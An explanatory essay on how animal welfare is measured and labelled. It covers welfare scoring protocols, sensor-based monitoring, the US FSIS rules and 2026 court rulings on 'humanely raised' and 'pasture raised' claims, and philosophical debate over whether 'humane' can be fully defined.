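One response is to keep the scores separate. *Science, values and animal welfare* (1995) argues that science should identify, correct and prevent particular problems instead of trying to measure an animal's overall welfare. An app could follow this advice by showing four scores and no total. The shopper would have to weigh the scores herself, but she would see Farm A's score of 15.

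Welfare Quality's *Assessment protocol for poultry* (2009) lists measures for laying hens but doesn't explain how to calculate scores from them, so neither free-range nor caged hens had an overall score when the protocols came out. It also leaves out the hatchery, where the male chicks die, and has no measures for hens at slaughter. Researchers have been slow to agree on how to combine measures. *Animal Welfare and Values*, a report for the Australian egg industry by Fisher, Hemsworth and colleagues, found little agreement among them.

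### Measuring the barn or the animal

An *input-based* measure records what an animal is given, such as floor space, while an *outcome-based* measure records the animal's own condition, such as lameness. Welfare Quality prefers outcome-based measures because the same barn can suit one animal and not another, and two farmers can manage identical barns very differently. De Graaf, in *Sensitivity of the integrated Welfare Quality® scores to changing values*, adds that inputs tend to show the risk of a problem, while outcomes show the problem more directly.

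Inputs are still useful. Welfare Quality assesses thirst in pigs by counting drinkers and checking whether they are clean, because pigs show signs of dehydration only in extreme cases. Checking inputs also lets an inspector object to a dangerous floor before an animal slips on it. And people who define welfare as natural living consider access to pasture part of welfare itself rather than a proxy for it.

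Outcomes need thresholds too, because the choice of cut-off can determine whether most cows count as lame. *Evaluation of 'In-Parlour Scoring' (IPS) to Detect Lameness in Dairy Cows* reports lameness on eleven farms, using a five-point scale for how cows walk. If a score of 2 or more counts as lame, 59.7% of the cows were lame, but if the cut-off is 3, only 17.3% were.

A snapshot also doesn't show how long a problem lasts. Cynthia Schuck-Paim and Wladimir Alonso's Welfare Footprint method estimates the time an animal spends in pain at four intensities: annoying, hurtful, disabling and excruciating. Researchers divide an injury into stages, estimate how long each stage lasts, and assign a probability to each intensity using evidence such as behaviour and response to painkillers. They then multiply the resulting times by the share of animals affected.

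Suppose an injury lasts ten days, and the researchers assign a 30% probability to disabling pain and 70% to hurtful pain. The expected time is three days of disabling pain and seven of hurtful pain. If 40% of a flock has the injury, the expected time for the average hen is 1.2 days of disabling pain and 2.8 of hurtful pain.

This could help with the free-range flock, because the researchers could estimate the hours of pain from each cause of death and compare them with the hours that caged hens spend frustrated, instead of counting every death equally. The probabilities are still judgements, however, and another team might put 50% on disabling pain. The method also doesn't specify how many hours of annoying pain are as bad as one hour of disabling pain. Anyone who wants a single total has to choose that number, much as Welfare Quality had to choose how far good feeding can make up for bad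 health. A total of pain alone would also leave out whatever the hens enjoyed.

### Cameras and microphones

An assessor may visit a farm for one day, while a camera above the milking parlour's exit can record every cow several times a day. Software can estimate lameness from the curve of a cow's back and the rhythm of her steps. Developers usually need people to score the same cows to train and test the software, so its accuracy measures how closely its scores match theirs.

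On the eleven farms above, a system that perfectly copied the assessors with a cut-off of 2 would report more than three times as many lame cows as one with a cut-off of 3, yet both could be described as 100% accurate. The results also depend on whose judgements the system learns from. Farmers often underestimate how many of their cows are lame, according to *Association between Lameness and Indicators of Dairy Cow Welfare*, so software trained on their records would probably miss some of the same cows.

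Distress is harder to check because nobody can see it directly. Élodie Briefer and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on 7,414 calls from 411 pigs, and it separated positive from negative calls with 91.5% accuracy. The researchers had labelled the calls mainly by situation, so calls made during castration or isolation were negative and calls made during suckling were positive. These labels are sensible, but a call from a pig that was bored while suckling would still count as positive. Axiu Mao and colleagues (2022) reported about 95% accuracy for distress calls in chickens, again measured against recordings that people had labelled.

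A farmer also can't infer from high accuracy in such a study how many alarms will be false. If one call in a hundred is a distress call, and a microphone system catches 95% of distress calls and wrongly flags 5% of other calls, then out of 10,000 calls it flags 95 correctly and 495 wrongly. About five alarms in six would be false, and a farmer might reasonably start to ignore the alarms.

Veissier and colleagues explain that Welfare Quality scored farms by criterion instead of by animal mainly for practical reasons, since an assessor can't follow hundreds of cows one by one. Cameras with software that recognised each cow could make scoring by animal practical. The scores could then distinguish a farm where many cows have one problem each from a farm where a few cows have all of them.

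## The label "humanely raised" and how it is checked

Shoppers can't inspect the farm their chicken came from, so they have to rely on the label. In the United States, a company that wants to print "humanely raised" on meat or poultry needs advance approval from the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), the part of the Department of Agriculture that checks whether such labels are truthful. But FSIS leaves the definition of "humanely raised" to the company, or to an outside organisation that certifies the company's farms.

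### What FSIS asks for

FSIS set out the current rules in an August 2024 guideline. It groups "humanely raised" with "ethically raised" and "raised with care", and approves such claims only if the label names whoever set the standard and explains what the claim means (FSIS, 2024). The guideline gives the example of an invented farm, TMB Ranch, which would print "TMB Ranch defines raised with care as", followed by its explanation. If the ranch has published its standard online, it can print the web address instead of the explanation. If a certifier set the standard, the label must carry the certifier's name, web address and any logo, with an asterisk or other symbol linking them to the claim.

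This format would suit a database quite well. An app could store the name of whoever defined "humanely raised" along with the claim, as the mapper wanted to do with the certifier for "kosher". Users could then filter by the names they trust, though somebody would still have to read the definitions.

The company also has to send FSIS evidence with its application. For an animal welfare claim, the guideline lists:

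1. a written explanation of what the claim means and of the controls that keep it true from birth to slaughter, or for whatever period the claim covers;
2. a signed and dated description of how the farm raises the animals;
3. a description of how the company traces the meat and keeps it separate from other meat, from slaughter to sale;
4. a description of how it identifies and separates animals that don't meet the standard;
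5. a current certificate, if a certifier is involved.

The company reports the first four itself. FSIS has no authority over farms, and its inspectors at the meat plant check that the label records are on file. It therefore "strongly encourages" companies to use a certifier, who can visit the farm. The certifier should be independent of the company that pays it, employ auditors who know the subject, and have the power to withdraw a certificate. It should audit "routinely", but the guideline does not specify how often.

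A company can instead pay auditors from another branch of the Department of Agriculture to verify that it follows its own standard. Those auditors do visit the premises, but even a thorough audit shows only that the farm meets the company's standard, which may be weak.

Laboratories can check a few kinds of label claim. FSIS (2024) reported in the Federal Register that government scientists analysed liver and kidney samples from 189 cattle intended for sale as "raised without antibiotics" and found antibiotic residues in 37 of them, about 20%. Some of the producers may have mixed up their animals rather than lied. Nobody can run a similar test for "humanely raised", so the share of false welfare claims could be higher or lower than 20%.

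The guideline replaced a version from December 2019 and states that it does not have the force of law. FSIS mentions no later revision on its web page for the guideline.

### A definition that covers only the feed

The Animal Welfare Institute (AWI), an advocacy group for higher-welfare farming, has criticised one of the guideline's sample labels. Its *Comments on FSIS Guideline on Substantiating Animal-Raising or Environment-Related Labeling Claims* (2024) describe a packet of frozen chicken breasts labelled "humanely raised", which the label defines as "fed all vegetarian diet with no animal by products". AWI objects that this definition leaves out beak trimming, how fast the breed grows, transport and slaughter. It adds that a vegetarian diet does nothing in itself for a chicken's welfare and may even suggest poor welfare, because chickens are naturally omnivores.

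The stronger objection is about what the definition leaves out. An omnivore can stay healthy on plants if the feed contains the right nutrients, so the diet is a problem mainly for people who think a chicken should live naturally and eat insects. But even if the diet were ideal, the definition would cover only one part of the bird's welfare, just as floor area does, so a farm could meet it while keeping its chickens in misery. The packet is not a real product, but FSIS presumably chose the illustration to show companies what it would approve.

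The guideline also defines "vegetarian fed" to mean that the animal ate only plant-based feed, apart from its mother's milk. Feed containing whey does not qualify unless the label mentions the whey, so the diet is closer to what people call vegan.

FSIS compares the farm with the company's definition, but it has no written test for whether that definition fits the word "humane". It could still reject a bad definition, because the law forbids misleading labels. But without such a test, it would have trouble explaining to a company why that company's definition was too weak when another's was acceptable.

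Printing the definition helps shoppers who read it, but AWI doubts that many do, since companies typically print it in tiny letters. Two packets with the same claim on the front may also define it quite differently, so a shopper comparing twenty packets would have to read twenty definitions, some of them on websites.

### The records behind 97 claims

AWI has also tried to find out how strictly FSIS applies its own rules. For a 2023 report, AWI filed freedom of information requests for the approval files behind 97 claims, mostly "humanely raised" and similar phrases, on dozens of meat and poultry products.

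| What AWI found | Claims |
|---|---|
| FSIS could provide no application | 48 |
| Application with no relevant evidence | 6 |
| Application with evidence that AWI judged insufficient | 28 |
| The rest | 15 |

AWI concluded that 82 of the 97 claims, or 85%, lacked sufficient evidence. It has campaigned for stricter labels for years, so a neutral reviewer might have accepted some of the 28 claims whose evidence AWI found relevant but insufficient. Even if we accept all 28, the other 54 claims, more than half of the total, had no application or no relevant evidence.

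FSIS may have lost the 48 missing applications, in which case the claims might have been well supported, or the companies may have printed the claims without applying for approval. Either way, FSIS could not produce any evidence for them. AWI chose which claims to ask about, so the 85% is not an estimate for all American meat labels.

An earlier AWI review of a different claim had similar results. In a 2016 petition, AWI reported on the files for 88 poultry products labelled "free range" or "range grown". FSIS had approved 17 of them without any evidence from the producer and another 44 based on brief affidavits.

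### Why FSIS will not fix a definition

FSIS gives several reasons for not defining animal-raising claims in its regulations. It thinks a list of permitted claims would be impractical to maintain because farming practices vary and keep developing. It also worries that a fixed definition could discourage improvements, since a producer who found a better way to raise animals might lose the right to a claim defined around the old way. And it says shoppers' expectations change, including what they understand "humanely raised" to mean.

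AWI replies that FSIS offers no evidence for this last point. In each of four AWI surveys between 2013 and 2021, at least 80% of consumers said that "humanely raised" should appear only on products from farms that exceed the industry's minimum standards of care. In 2021, 84% agreed that such broad claims should rest on meaningful, measurable standards, and 78% agreed that producers should not be allowed to set their own definition.

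The surveys are good evidence that people expect "humanely raised" to mean better than usual, but weaker evidence that its meaning has stayed the same. If the industry's minimum rises, "better than the minimum" becomes more demanding, so people could have given the same answer in 2013 and 2021 while expecting different treatment for the animals. Few people would be likely to object to "meaningful, measurable standards" anyway. AWI also replies, more convincingly, that even if expectations do change, FSIS still has a legal duty to stop misleading labels in the meantime.

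Whether a definition would hinder innovation depends on how FSIS would write it. A rule requiring a particular perch design could keep farmers from adopting a better one, whereas farmers could meet a limit on the number of lame birds by any method.

FSIS already defines some claims in the guideline. "Grass fed" cattle, for example, must eat only forage after weaning and have continuous access to pasture during the growing season. It issued versions of the guideline in 2016, 2019 and 2024, so it can evidently update definitions without writing them into regulations. "Humanely raised" would be much harder to define than "grass fed", because people disagree about what it should include. But FSIS could set a minimum without settling every disagreement, for instance by refusing any definition that mentions only feed.

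FSIS has also cited cost. In 2014 AWI asked it to require independent certification for animal welfare claims. FSIS refused in 2019, saying many small businesses sell too little meat to afford it. AWI points out that this is no reason to exempt large companies. In 2024 FSIS said it was looking for cheaper certification programmes. If it finds them, AWI wants it to require certification from small producers too.

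AWI's own proposal also needs a threshold. AWI wants certified farms to exceed normal industry practice, comply with every part of the certifier's standard and undergo an audit at least every 15 months. It suggests Step 2 of the scheme run by Global Animal Partnership (GAP), a certifier that grades farms in steps, as a possible guide to the minimum. Yet AWI complained in its petition on "free range" that Step 2 did not require outdoor access. Chickens that never go outside might therefore qualify as "humanely raised" under AWI's minimum, which would probably surprise many shoppers.

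In 2022 the campaign group PETA asked FSIS to stop approving animal-raising claims altogether because the agency has no authority over farms. FSIS answered that this would in effect ban truthful claims along with false ones, and might violate the constitutional right to free speech.

### "Free range" and "pasture raised"

Claims about where an animal lived should be easier to define than "humanely raised", and FSIS has defined them more specifically. For "free range" chicken, the producer must show that the birds had continuous, free access to the outside throughout their normal growing cycle. The guideline sets no minimum area or number of exits, and the ground outside can be bare. FSIS declined to adopt AWI's proposal for shelter, living vegetation, at least 5 square feet (about 0.5 m²) of outdoor space per chicken, and enough exits for every bird to get out easily.

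For "pasture raised", FSIS encourages producers to document that the animals spent most of their lives on land mostly covered with rooted plants. This differs from requiring outdoor access, because a chicken can have access to a field and never enter it. It is also hard to meet for chickens bred for meat, which often live only six or seven weeks and need warmth for the first few.

The wording largely follows a 2023 petition from Perdue Farms, a large chicken producer, which argued that shoppers see "pasture raised" as the better and more expensive category. Companies that pay for real pasture benefit when cheaper rivals can't use the same words. But FSIS only "strongly encourages" the additional evidence, and chicken producers don't have to explain either term on the label.

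None of this applies to eggs in their shells, which the Food and Drug Administration regulates. In *Pastured Poultry Producers Urge FDA to Align "Pasture-Raised" Egg Labeling*, the American Pastured Poultry Producers Association (2026) asked that agency to adopt FSIS's wording for egg cartons. The association represents farmers who would benefit, and it calls the standard "enforceable", although FSIS calls it non-binding.

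Private certifiers have filled part of the gap. Judge Bress (2026), in *Rusoff v. The Happy Group, Inc*, a federal appeal ruling about egg cartons, compares the outdoor space that four organisations require for each laying hen: the American Humane Association (AHA), Humane Farm Animal Care (HFAC), GAP and the supermarket chain Whole Foods. Some farms use *rotation*, moving the hens between sections of a field so that the grass can recover.

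| Standard | "Free range", per hen | "Pasture raised", per hen |
|---|---|---|
| AHA | about 22 sq ft, or 5.5 at a time with rotation | about 27 sq ft at a time with rotation |
| HFAC | at least 2 sq ft | about 22 sq ft with rotation |
| GAP | no figure given | 5 sq ft with rotation, 10 without |
| Whole Foods | no figure given | enough land for the grass to survive |

A hen on rotated land can therefore have slightly less space at one time under GAP's "pasture raised" standard than under AHA's "free range" standard. An app that ranked every "pasture raised" egg above every "free range" egg would sometimes favour the hen with less space. Whole Foods' rule tests the condition of the land instead of setting a number of square feet, so the same field might support more hens in a wet year than in a dry one.

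Certifiers regulate more than outdoor space. Animal Welfare Approved, a stricter programme, forbids beak trimming, while HFAC allows it for young chicks. HFAC inspects farms every year and GAP every 15 months. A shopper who cares most about beak trimming could reasonably rank the certifiers differently from one who cares most about access to grass.

### What a reasonable buyer would understand

Buyers who feel misled can sue, and American courts apply a different test from FSIS's. They ask whether a significant portion of the public, or of a company's target customers, could be misled while acting reasonably. The company's or the trade's definition of a word matters mainly as evidence of what buyers take it to mean. Two 2026 rulings on eggs apply this test at different stages of a lawsuit.

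Eggland's Best printed inside its "cage free" egg cartons that every hen was "free to roam in a pleasant, natural environment". According to the complaint in *Janecyk v. Eggland's Best, Inc* (Northern District of Illinois, 2026), the hens lived in windowless buildings of concrete, metal and dirt, some with as little as one square foot each. The buyers who sued said that cage-free eggs usually cost 7% more than conventional ones, but that Eggland's Best charged up to 25% more, close to the 26% premium for free-range eggs.

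The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that its hens met various states' legal definitions of "cage free", which allow farmers to keep hens indoors. Some of those laws require perches, nest boxes and similar fittings so that hens can show natural behaviour, and the company cited this to defend the word "natural". The court replied that the buyers disputed the additional promise, not the "cage free" claim, and that a "cage free" label does not correct that promise because cage-free hens may live indoors or outdoors.

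The company also called the message *puffery*, the legal term for vague praise that no sensible buyer relies on, such as "magnificent". The judge accepted that "pleasant" might be puffery on its own, but found that the whole sentence was a verifiable promise about how the hens lived. In a 2024 case, another judge had dismissed a complaint about "farm fresh" eggs from caged hens, but this judge considered that case different because "farm fresh" does not describe the hens' housing.

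The court let the claims for money go ahead. It dismissed the request for an order against the company, because buyers who now know about the hens are unlikely to be fooled again. At this stage a judge must assume the complaint is true, so the court did not find that the hens lived as the buyers alleged or that the message had misled anyone. It expressly left open that evidence may show buyers understood the message to include crowded indoor barns.

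In the second case, Happy Egg cartons carried the words "free range" and "pasture raised on over 8 acres". Nobody alleged that the hens were caged or that the eight acres did not exist. But readers can't work out the space per hen from the acreage without the number of hens. Eight acres is about 348,000 square feet, which would give 12,000 hens 29 square feet each and 60,000 hens less than 6.

The two named buyers argued that "pasture raised" implied compliance with the AHA and HFAC standards, which they called dominant in the industry. They wanted to bring a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of many. A court allows this only if the questions all the buyers share outweigh those that differ between them.

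Their evidence on what buyers understood was poor. One expert had photographed egg cartons in shops near his home in Seattle, although the buyers he was meant to describe lived in California and New York. He admitted that he was not an expert in egg standards, and the trial court excluded his opinion. A second expert surveyed people and found that those who saw "pasture raised" on the carton concluded that the eggs were pasture-raised. As Bress noted, this did not establish what they thought the term meant.

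The named buyers' own understanding of the phrase did not support their theory either. One thought it meant traditional farming, with hens that roamed the land and ate a good diet free of pesticides, hormones and antibiotics. The other thought the hens lived outdoors except in bad weather. Neither knew the details of the AHA or HFAC standards.

The trial court had nevertheless allowed the class action, partly because the survey suggested the words mattered to shoppers. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, reversed that decision. It held that the buyers had no shared proof of deception, and that evidence of what shoppers prefer or how much they paid could not replace it. It did not decide whether Happy Egg's label was misleading, what "pasture raised" means or whether a buyer could win an individual case.

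A better survey would have asked people how much outdoor time, grass and space they expected the hens to have, and compared their answers with conditions on Happy Egg's farms. If most people expected much more than the hens got, that could have been shared evidence of deception, even if none of them had heard of a certifier. If their answers varied as widely as those of the two named buyers, the survey would probably have helped the company.

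The two rulings treat vague words differently mostly because the cases were at different stages. A plausible complaint is enough to start a case, but a class action needs evidence. Commenting on the Eggland's Best case, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) warns that words such as "pleasant" and "natural" leave each buyer to apply her own standard, which gives lawyers something to sue over. In the Happy Egg case, the lack of an agreed standard protected the company, because the buyers could not prove that they had all been misled in the same way. If the Eggland's Best case reaches that stage, the buyers will also have to show what shoppers thought the carton meant. Few people would sue alone over a dollar or two on a box of eggs, so a company whose label means something different to every buyer may never have to defend it at trial.

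## Whether a moral word can be defined completely

A complete definition of "pasture raised" would be a set of checkable conditions that gives the right answer for every farm, and it would have helped the buyers in the egg lawsuits. Such a definition seems possible because "pasture raised" is mostly about grass. Some philosophers think "humane" may be impossible to define this way, however long the list of conditions. Their argument concerns *thick concepts*, a term that Bernard Williams introduced in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985).

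If a friend tells you that your neighbour did something wrong, you learn that she disapproves but not what he did. "Right", "wrong", "good" and "bad" are *thin* words. If she says he was cruel, you also learn that he probably made someone suffer, which makes "cruel" a *thick* word. Williams held that the world guides our use of thick words, since only certain acts can count as cruel. He thought these words also guide action, since the cruelty of an act is normally a reason not to do it.

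"Humane" both describes a thing and expresses approval of it. Calling a spreadsheet humane would be a misuse of the word. A farmer can consistently call his neighbour's barn humane and a waste of money, but he is still counting its humaneness in its favour.

"Vegetarian" is not a thick term, at least as ISO defines it. Someone who sees nothing wrong with eating meat could apply ISO's criteria as well as anyone, and would not be praising a soup by calling it vegetarian. Many people avoid meat for moral reasons, but ISO's criteria don't include those reasons. The production reading is closer to thick, because deciding what harms an animal requires deciding what is bad for it. The Vegan Society's definition also relies on "exploitation" and "cruelty", which are both thick.

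### Why a criterion might never fit

The argument comes from John McDowell's paper *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981). He was criticising philosophers who treat a moral judgement as a neutral description with an attitude added on. Applied to "humane", it runs roughly as follows:

1. To apply "humane" correctly to new cases, a person has to grasp its evaluative point, which is what the people who use the word care about.
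2. So humane acts need not share any pattern that someone could recognise without grasping that point.
3. A checkable criterion states a pattern of just that kind, such as an area of floor or a percentage of lame birds.
4. So no checkable criterion matches "humane" in every case.

Shooting a horse with a shattered leg, shutting hens in at night, letting them out in the morning, and leaving a nesting owl alone can all be humane. A visitor who had no idea why people care about animals could film all four and find nothing in common. Reducing suffering, which a scientist could measure, doesn't fully define the word, even if all four acts do it. A farmer who painlessly killed all his healthy hens tonight would prevent whatever suffering they had ahead of them, but hardly anyone would call that humane.

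*Shapelessness in Context* (Väyrynen, 2014) cites, among other examples, Margaret Little's remark that kicking a dog and forgetting to invite someone to a party might both be cruel. Philosophers call the supposed lack of a neutral pattern among such cases *shapelessness*. In *Shapelessness and the Thick*, Roberts (2011) finds it implausible that an outsider could learn to copy people's use of a word like "cruel" without engaging with their values. She suggests that the outsider would fail because there is no neutral pattern to find.

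Even if all the premises are true, they do not establish the conclusion, because humane acts could share a neutral pattern without having to. Väyrynen notes that McDowell claimed only to be removing a prejudice, and says the boldest conclusion he has seen anyone openly defend is that, for all we know, there is no pattern. The argument therefore supports only the weaker claim that nobody defining "humane" can assume a perfect definition exists.

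The cases a moral word applies to may also follow a pattern that nobody could find in a dictionary. Suppose moral inquiry showed that treatment is humane exactly when it keeps an animal's hours of pain below a certain number. That would not be the meaning of "humane", and people could understand the word without believing it. But once somebody had found the rule, a machine could apply it.

### Four replies

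In *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* (2013), Väyrynen questions whether the evaluation is part of a thick word's meaning. People who see nothing wrong with explicit sexual display tend to avoid the word "lewd". He thinks they avoid it because using the word usually conveys disapproval, although disapproval is not part of its meaning. If "humane" works the same way, a person might learn which treatment it describes without sharing or even understanding the praise.

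This would not make the word easy to define. In his later paper, Väyrynen argues that there may be no way to say what all cruel acts have in common without using "cruel", whether or not the word is evaluative. Philosophers have struggled to define even "horse" and "red" in other terms. On this view, the difficulty is not specific to moral words. In practice, though, people mostly agree when a definition of "horse" gives an odd result, whereas a definition of "humane" can give a result that half of them think is odd and half think is correct.

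Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From thick to thin*, accept that nobody can apply an interesting thick concept without making value judgements, but deny that this prevents us from separating its descriptive and evaluative parts. The descriptive part might only narrow the possibilities. For example, two people can agree that "distributively just" praises distributions for how they share things out, while one favours equal shares and the other thinks people should get what they deserve. They disagree about justice, but they can be using the same concept. McDowell and Williams assume instead that the descriptive part would have to settle every case by itself, as it does with a derogatory word that simply applies to Germans.

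Elstein and Hurka find a second value judgement inside the description of other thick concepts. Courage involves accepting harm for the sake of something worth more than the harm. The Spartans who died defending Greece were courageous, but someone who dies because he won't hand a robber a nickel is foolhardy, and we can't tell the two cases apart without judging what the goals were worth. Cruelty involves causing something bad for its own sake or with indifference, so surgeons before anaesthetics were not normally cruel, even though they caused great pain.

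On a similar analysis, treatment might be humane when it is good because it spares an animal every evil that nobody has a strong enough reason to cause. Someone then has to decide what counts as an evil, how strong the reasons must be, and whether cheaper eggs are a strong enough reason. Pain is obviously an evil, frustration probably is, and people who oppose slaughter would add an early death. Elstein and Hurka's example of nepotism shows how much can depend on such a judgement. Someone who thinks parents should care ten times as much about their child's happiness as about a stranger's will object to a parent who cares twenty times as much, but someone who thinks the proper ratio is thirty to one won't.

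This is useful to a programmer because it shows where the value judgements go, but it does not show that anyone can write them all down as rules. If rules cannot fully define "evil" and "strong enough reason", they cannot fully define "humane" either, as Elstein and Hurka acknowledge. Whether "humane" has a complete definition may therefore depend on whether rules could capture morality in general, which philosophers have not settled.

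Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, argue that the cases a moral word applies to share a pattern. People learn a moral word from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases, mostly in agreement with one another. This would be hard to explain if the examples had nothing in common except the word. Our verdicts also follow the facts closely. We may think someone did wrong by breaking a promise, change our minds when we learn that she did it to save a life, and change them back if we learn that many more people died as a result. Similarly, keeping hens indoors may look inhumane until we learn that there is bird flu outside, and inhumane again if they are still kept indoors after the outbreak ends.

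A follower of McDowell can answer that the examples share an evaluative point, and that learners pick this up. In *Shapelessness and predication*, Tsu finds no compelling argument against shapelessness here. But even if Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right, the pattern might be too complicated to print on a packet. A child can recognise her grandmother's walk without being able to describe it. Software trained on people's verdicts might pick up the pattern in a similar way, but a certifier needs rules that a farmer can read.

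The remaining premise, about what a checkable criterion is, also has exceptions. A certifier could forbid handlers from causing "unnecessary distress" and train inspectors to recognise it. This rule might match the meaning of "humane" quite closely, because inspectors would apply it using their own understanding of the word's point. But inspectors would sometimes disagree, and farmers could not be sure in advance whether they would pass.

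Finally, matching the word "in every case" is a very high standard, because the philosophers mean every possible case. A certifier only has to sort the farms that apply, and a rule could do this well even if it failed on cases that no applicant presents. However, farmers change their farms to meet the rules, so a case that was only imaginary when the certifier wrote the rule can turn up the following year.

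### Vague, open and contested words

*Vagueness* is one difficulty with defining "humane" that has nothing to do with whether the word is thick. If it is humane to give a hen one square metre, or 10,000 cm², then surely it is still humane to give her one square centimetre less. But if that is true at every step, we can repeat it 9,999 times and conclude that it is humane to give her 1 cm², which is less room than one of her feet takes up.

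Philosophers disagree about where this reasoning goes wrong, but a regulator can avoid the problem by choosing a threshold. Under a 750 cm² rule, a cage with 749 cm² per hen fails, although no hen could tell the difference. The exact number is arbitrary, but there can be good reasons for setting it within a certain range. Nonmoral words such as "tall" are vague in the same way.

Another difficulty is *open texture*, the possibility that a new kind of case will arise that a word's existing rules don't cover. Friedrich Waismann described it in *Verifiability* (1945), using the example of a creature that looks like a cat but grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. We have never needed a rule about whether such a creature would be a cat. Waismann thought more accurate rules could remedy vagueness but not open texture, because we can't foresee everything that might turn up.

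The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law. A rule against vehicles in a park clearly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. His critic Lon Fuller asked about a working truck from the Second World War that local patriots want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but a ban meant to keep the park quiet and safe gives little reason to object to it.

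Cultivated meat is a case that a definition of "vegetarian" might not anticipate. A similar case for "humane" would arise if breeders produced hens that could not feel pain or frustration. A floor-space rule would still classify these hens as humanely raised or not, but whoever wrote it would never have considered whether such hens need the space. To decide whether the rule should apply, we would have to ask what it was for, which is close to what McDowell meant by grasping the point.

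Words can also be *essentially contested*. In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), W. B. Gallie imagines a sport in which teams become champions by playing best, not by scoring most. One team is known for speed and another for strength, and each team's supporters insist that their team is the true champion. They all use "champions" as praise, but they disagree about what makes play good, and no rulebook settles the disagreement. Gallie thought people dispute "art", "democracy" and "social justice" in the same way. They keep arguing, often with good reasons, and can improve their own views by doing so.

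"Humane" resembles Gallie's examples because it is a word of praise and because people who favour health, feelings or natural living give different weight to different parts of an animal's life. But Gallie also required the competing sides to look back to an example they all admire, and it is less clear that "humane" has one. Either way, a more precise number would not end the dispute between someone who thinks painless slaughter can be humane and someone who thinks it can't, because each would understand the other's definition and still reject it.

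### Replacing the word

Rudolf Carnap, a German-born philosopher of science, answered all these difficulties differently, by arguing that a definition doesn't have to match the word it replaces. He used the term *explication* for replacing an unclear concept with a more exact one for a particular purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, his example was "fish", which people once applied to whales. Zoologists found it more useful to exclude whales, and disagreeing with the old concept doesn't make theirs defective. After astronomers discovered Eris, an icy object more massive than Pluto, they similarly redefined "planet" to exclude both.

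Carnap thought an explication should first make clear which use of a word it will replace. "Humane" also applies to slaughter, so someone defining "humanely raised" has to say whether the definition covers only the animal's time on the farm. The new concept should then meet four requirements, each to a sufficient degree: similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity.

This invented definition covers the lives of chickens raised for meat up to the day they leave the farm. A flock is humanely raised if no more than 3% of the birds die early, no more than 2% of the survivors are lame, and every bird always has access to dry litter and daylight.

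*Similarity* requires that people can use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one. The definition does fairly well, since it excludes filthy sheds full of crippled birds. But it excludes a devoted farmer who loses 4% of her flock in a heatwave, and it includes a farm where workers kick the birds without laming many of them. Carnap allowed considerable differences if they served a purpose. Excluding the unlucky farmer might be worthwhile, because it gives farmers a reason to install better ventilation. Including the farm where workers kick birds has no such advantage, so the definition should also have a condition on how workers treat the birds.

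It is less *exact* than it looks, because "lame" still needs a scale and a cut-off, and the choice of cut-off can change the result a lot, as it did for the dairy cows.

Carnap considered a concept *fruitful* mainly if it helped scientists state general laws. His example was replacing "warmer", which depends on how things feel, with "temperature", which appears in the laws of gases. "Humanely raised" is not very fruitful in this sense. A researcher might find that slower-growing breeds are less often lame, but she would probably learn more from separate figures for lameness and deaths than from a single yes-or-no label. Brun (2015) distinguishes explication, which redesigns a concept for theoretical purposes, from making a word more exact for purely practical reasons. Defining a food label is mostly practical, so a better question is whether the definition helps shoppers choose and farmers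 improve.

Carnap ranked *simplicity* last. The definition has three conditions and would fit on a packet. Adding conditions on handling, transport and the hatchery would make it more similar to the word's ordinary meaning but harder to read and more expensive to check.

No explication of a moral word can be uniquely correct, because the best definition depends on its purpose. A certifier and a poultry scientist could reasonably use different definitions, provided they keep their data separate.

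P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that replacing a concept in this way only serves "to change the subject" and does not solve a philosophical problem about the original concept. He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart. Similarly, if a shopper wonders whether it is right to raise a chicken for slaughter, a certifier would not answer her question by telling her that less than 2% of the flock was lame.

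Carnap replied that many traditional problems arise only because ordinary language is confused, so a clearer language should make them disappear. This may be right about some puzzles, but the shopper's question doesn't seem confused. Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's critique of explication as a method in philosophy*, argues that Strawson's objection is subtler than the slogan suggests. We also use everyday concepts outside science, in places like courtrooms and kitchens, and the problems they raise come from those wider uses. If a bath feels warm to one person and cool to another, a physicist can measure its temperature, but she can't determine from the reading whether the bath is really warm.

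The objection is weaker against someone who also keeps the old concept. Pinder distinguishes a full explication, which replaces the old concept within some field, from a partial one, which only adds a new concept. After a full explication of "warmer", a physicist could still say at dinner that the potatoes are warmer than the carrots. Similarly, an inspector could apply the three conditions while everyone else used "humane" to argue about whether those conditions were strict enough.

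Food labels make this harder because they use the same words for the ordinary concept and the defined one. A shopper who sees "humanely raised" will probably take it in the ordinary sense, while the company may mean only its own definition. American courts take a position close to Strawson's, since they ask what reasonable buyers understand and not what the company meant. A certifier could avoid much of the confusion by giving its standard a different name, such as "welfare grade B", though this would probably reduce sales.

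### Findings that depend on a definition

Whether the hypothesis "hens have better welfare in aviaries than in cages" is true depends partly on what welfare is. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Alexandrova calls such hypotheses *mixed claims*, meaning empirical claims about a cause or a statistical relation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgement. One of her examples is that long commutes are associated with lower well-being.

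Values also affect science in more familiar ways. A scientist may study hens because she cares about them, or may demand stronger evidence before calling a drug safe. A definition of welfare differs from these choices because it builds a moral standard into the thing she is measuring.

Some philosophers have wanted to keep such standards out of science. Ernest Nagel distinguished *appraising*, or endorsing an ideal and judging things by it, from *estimating*, or reporting how far something has the features an ideal requires. Alexandrova interprets this as a proposal to put the value judgement after an "if". A scientist would then say, "If welfare is health and survival, these hens do better in cages", without saying whether that definition of welfare is right.

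Alexandrova argues that reporting a disputed result this way only moves the value judgement elsewhere, because somebody still has to choose what follows the "if". Using the public's definition won't work when the public disagrees. Researchers can't test every definition either, since people have taken human well-being to be knowledge of God or a meditative state. This last objection is weaker for hens, because there are fewer serious accounts of a hen's welfare and a researcher could report results for three of them.

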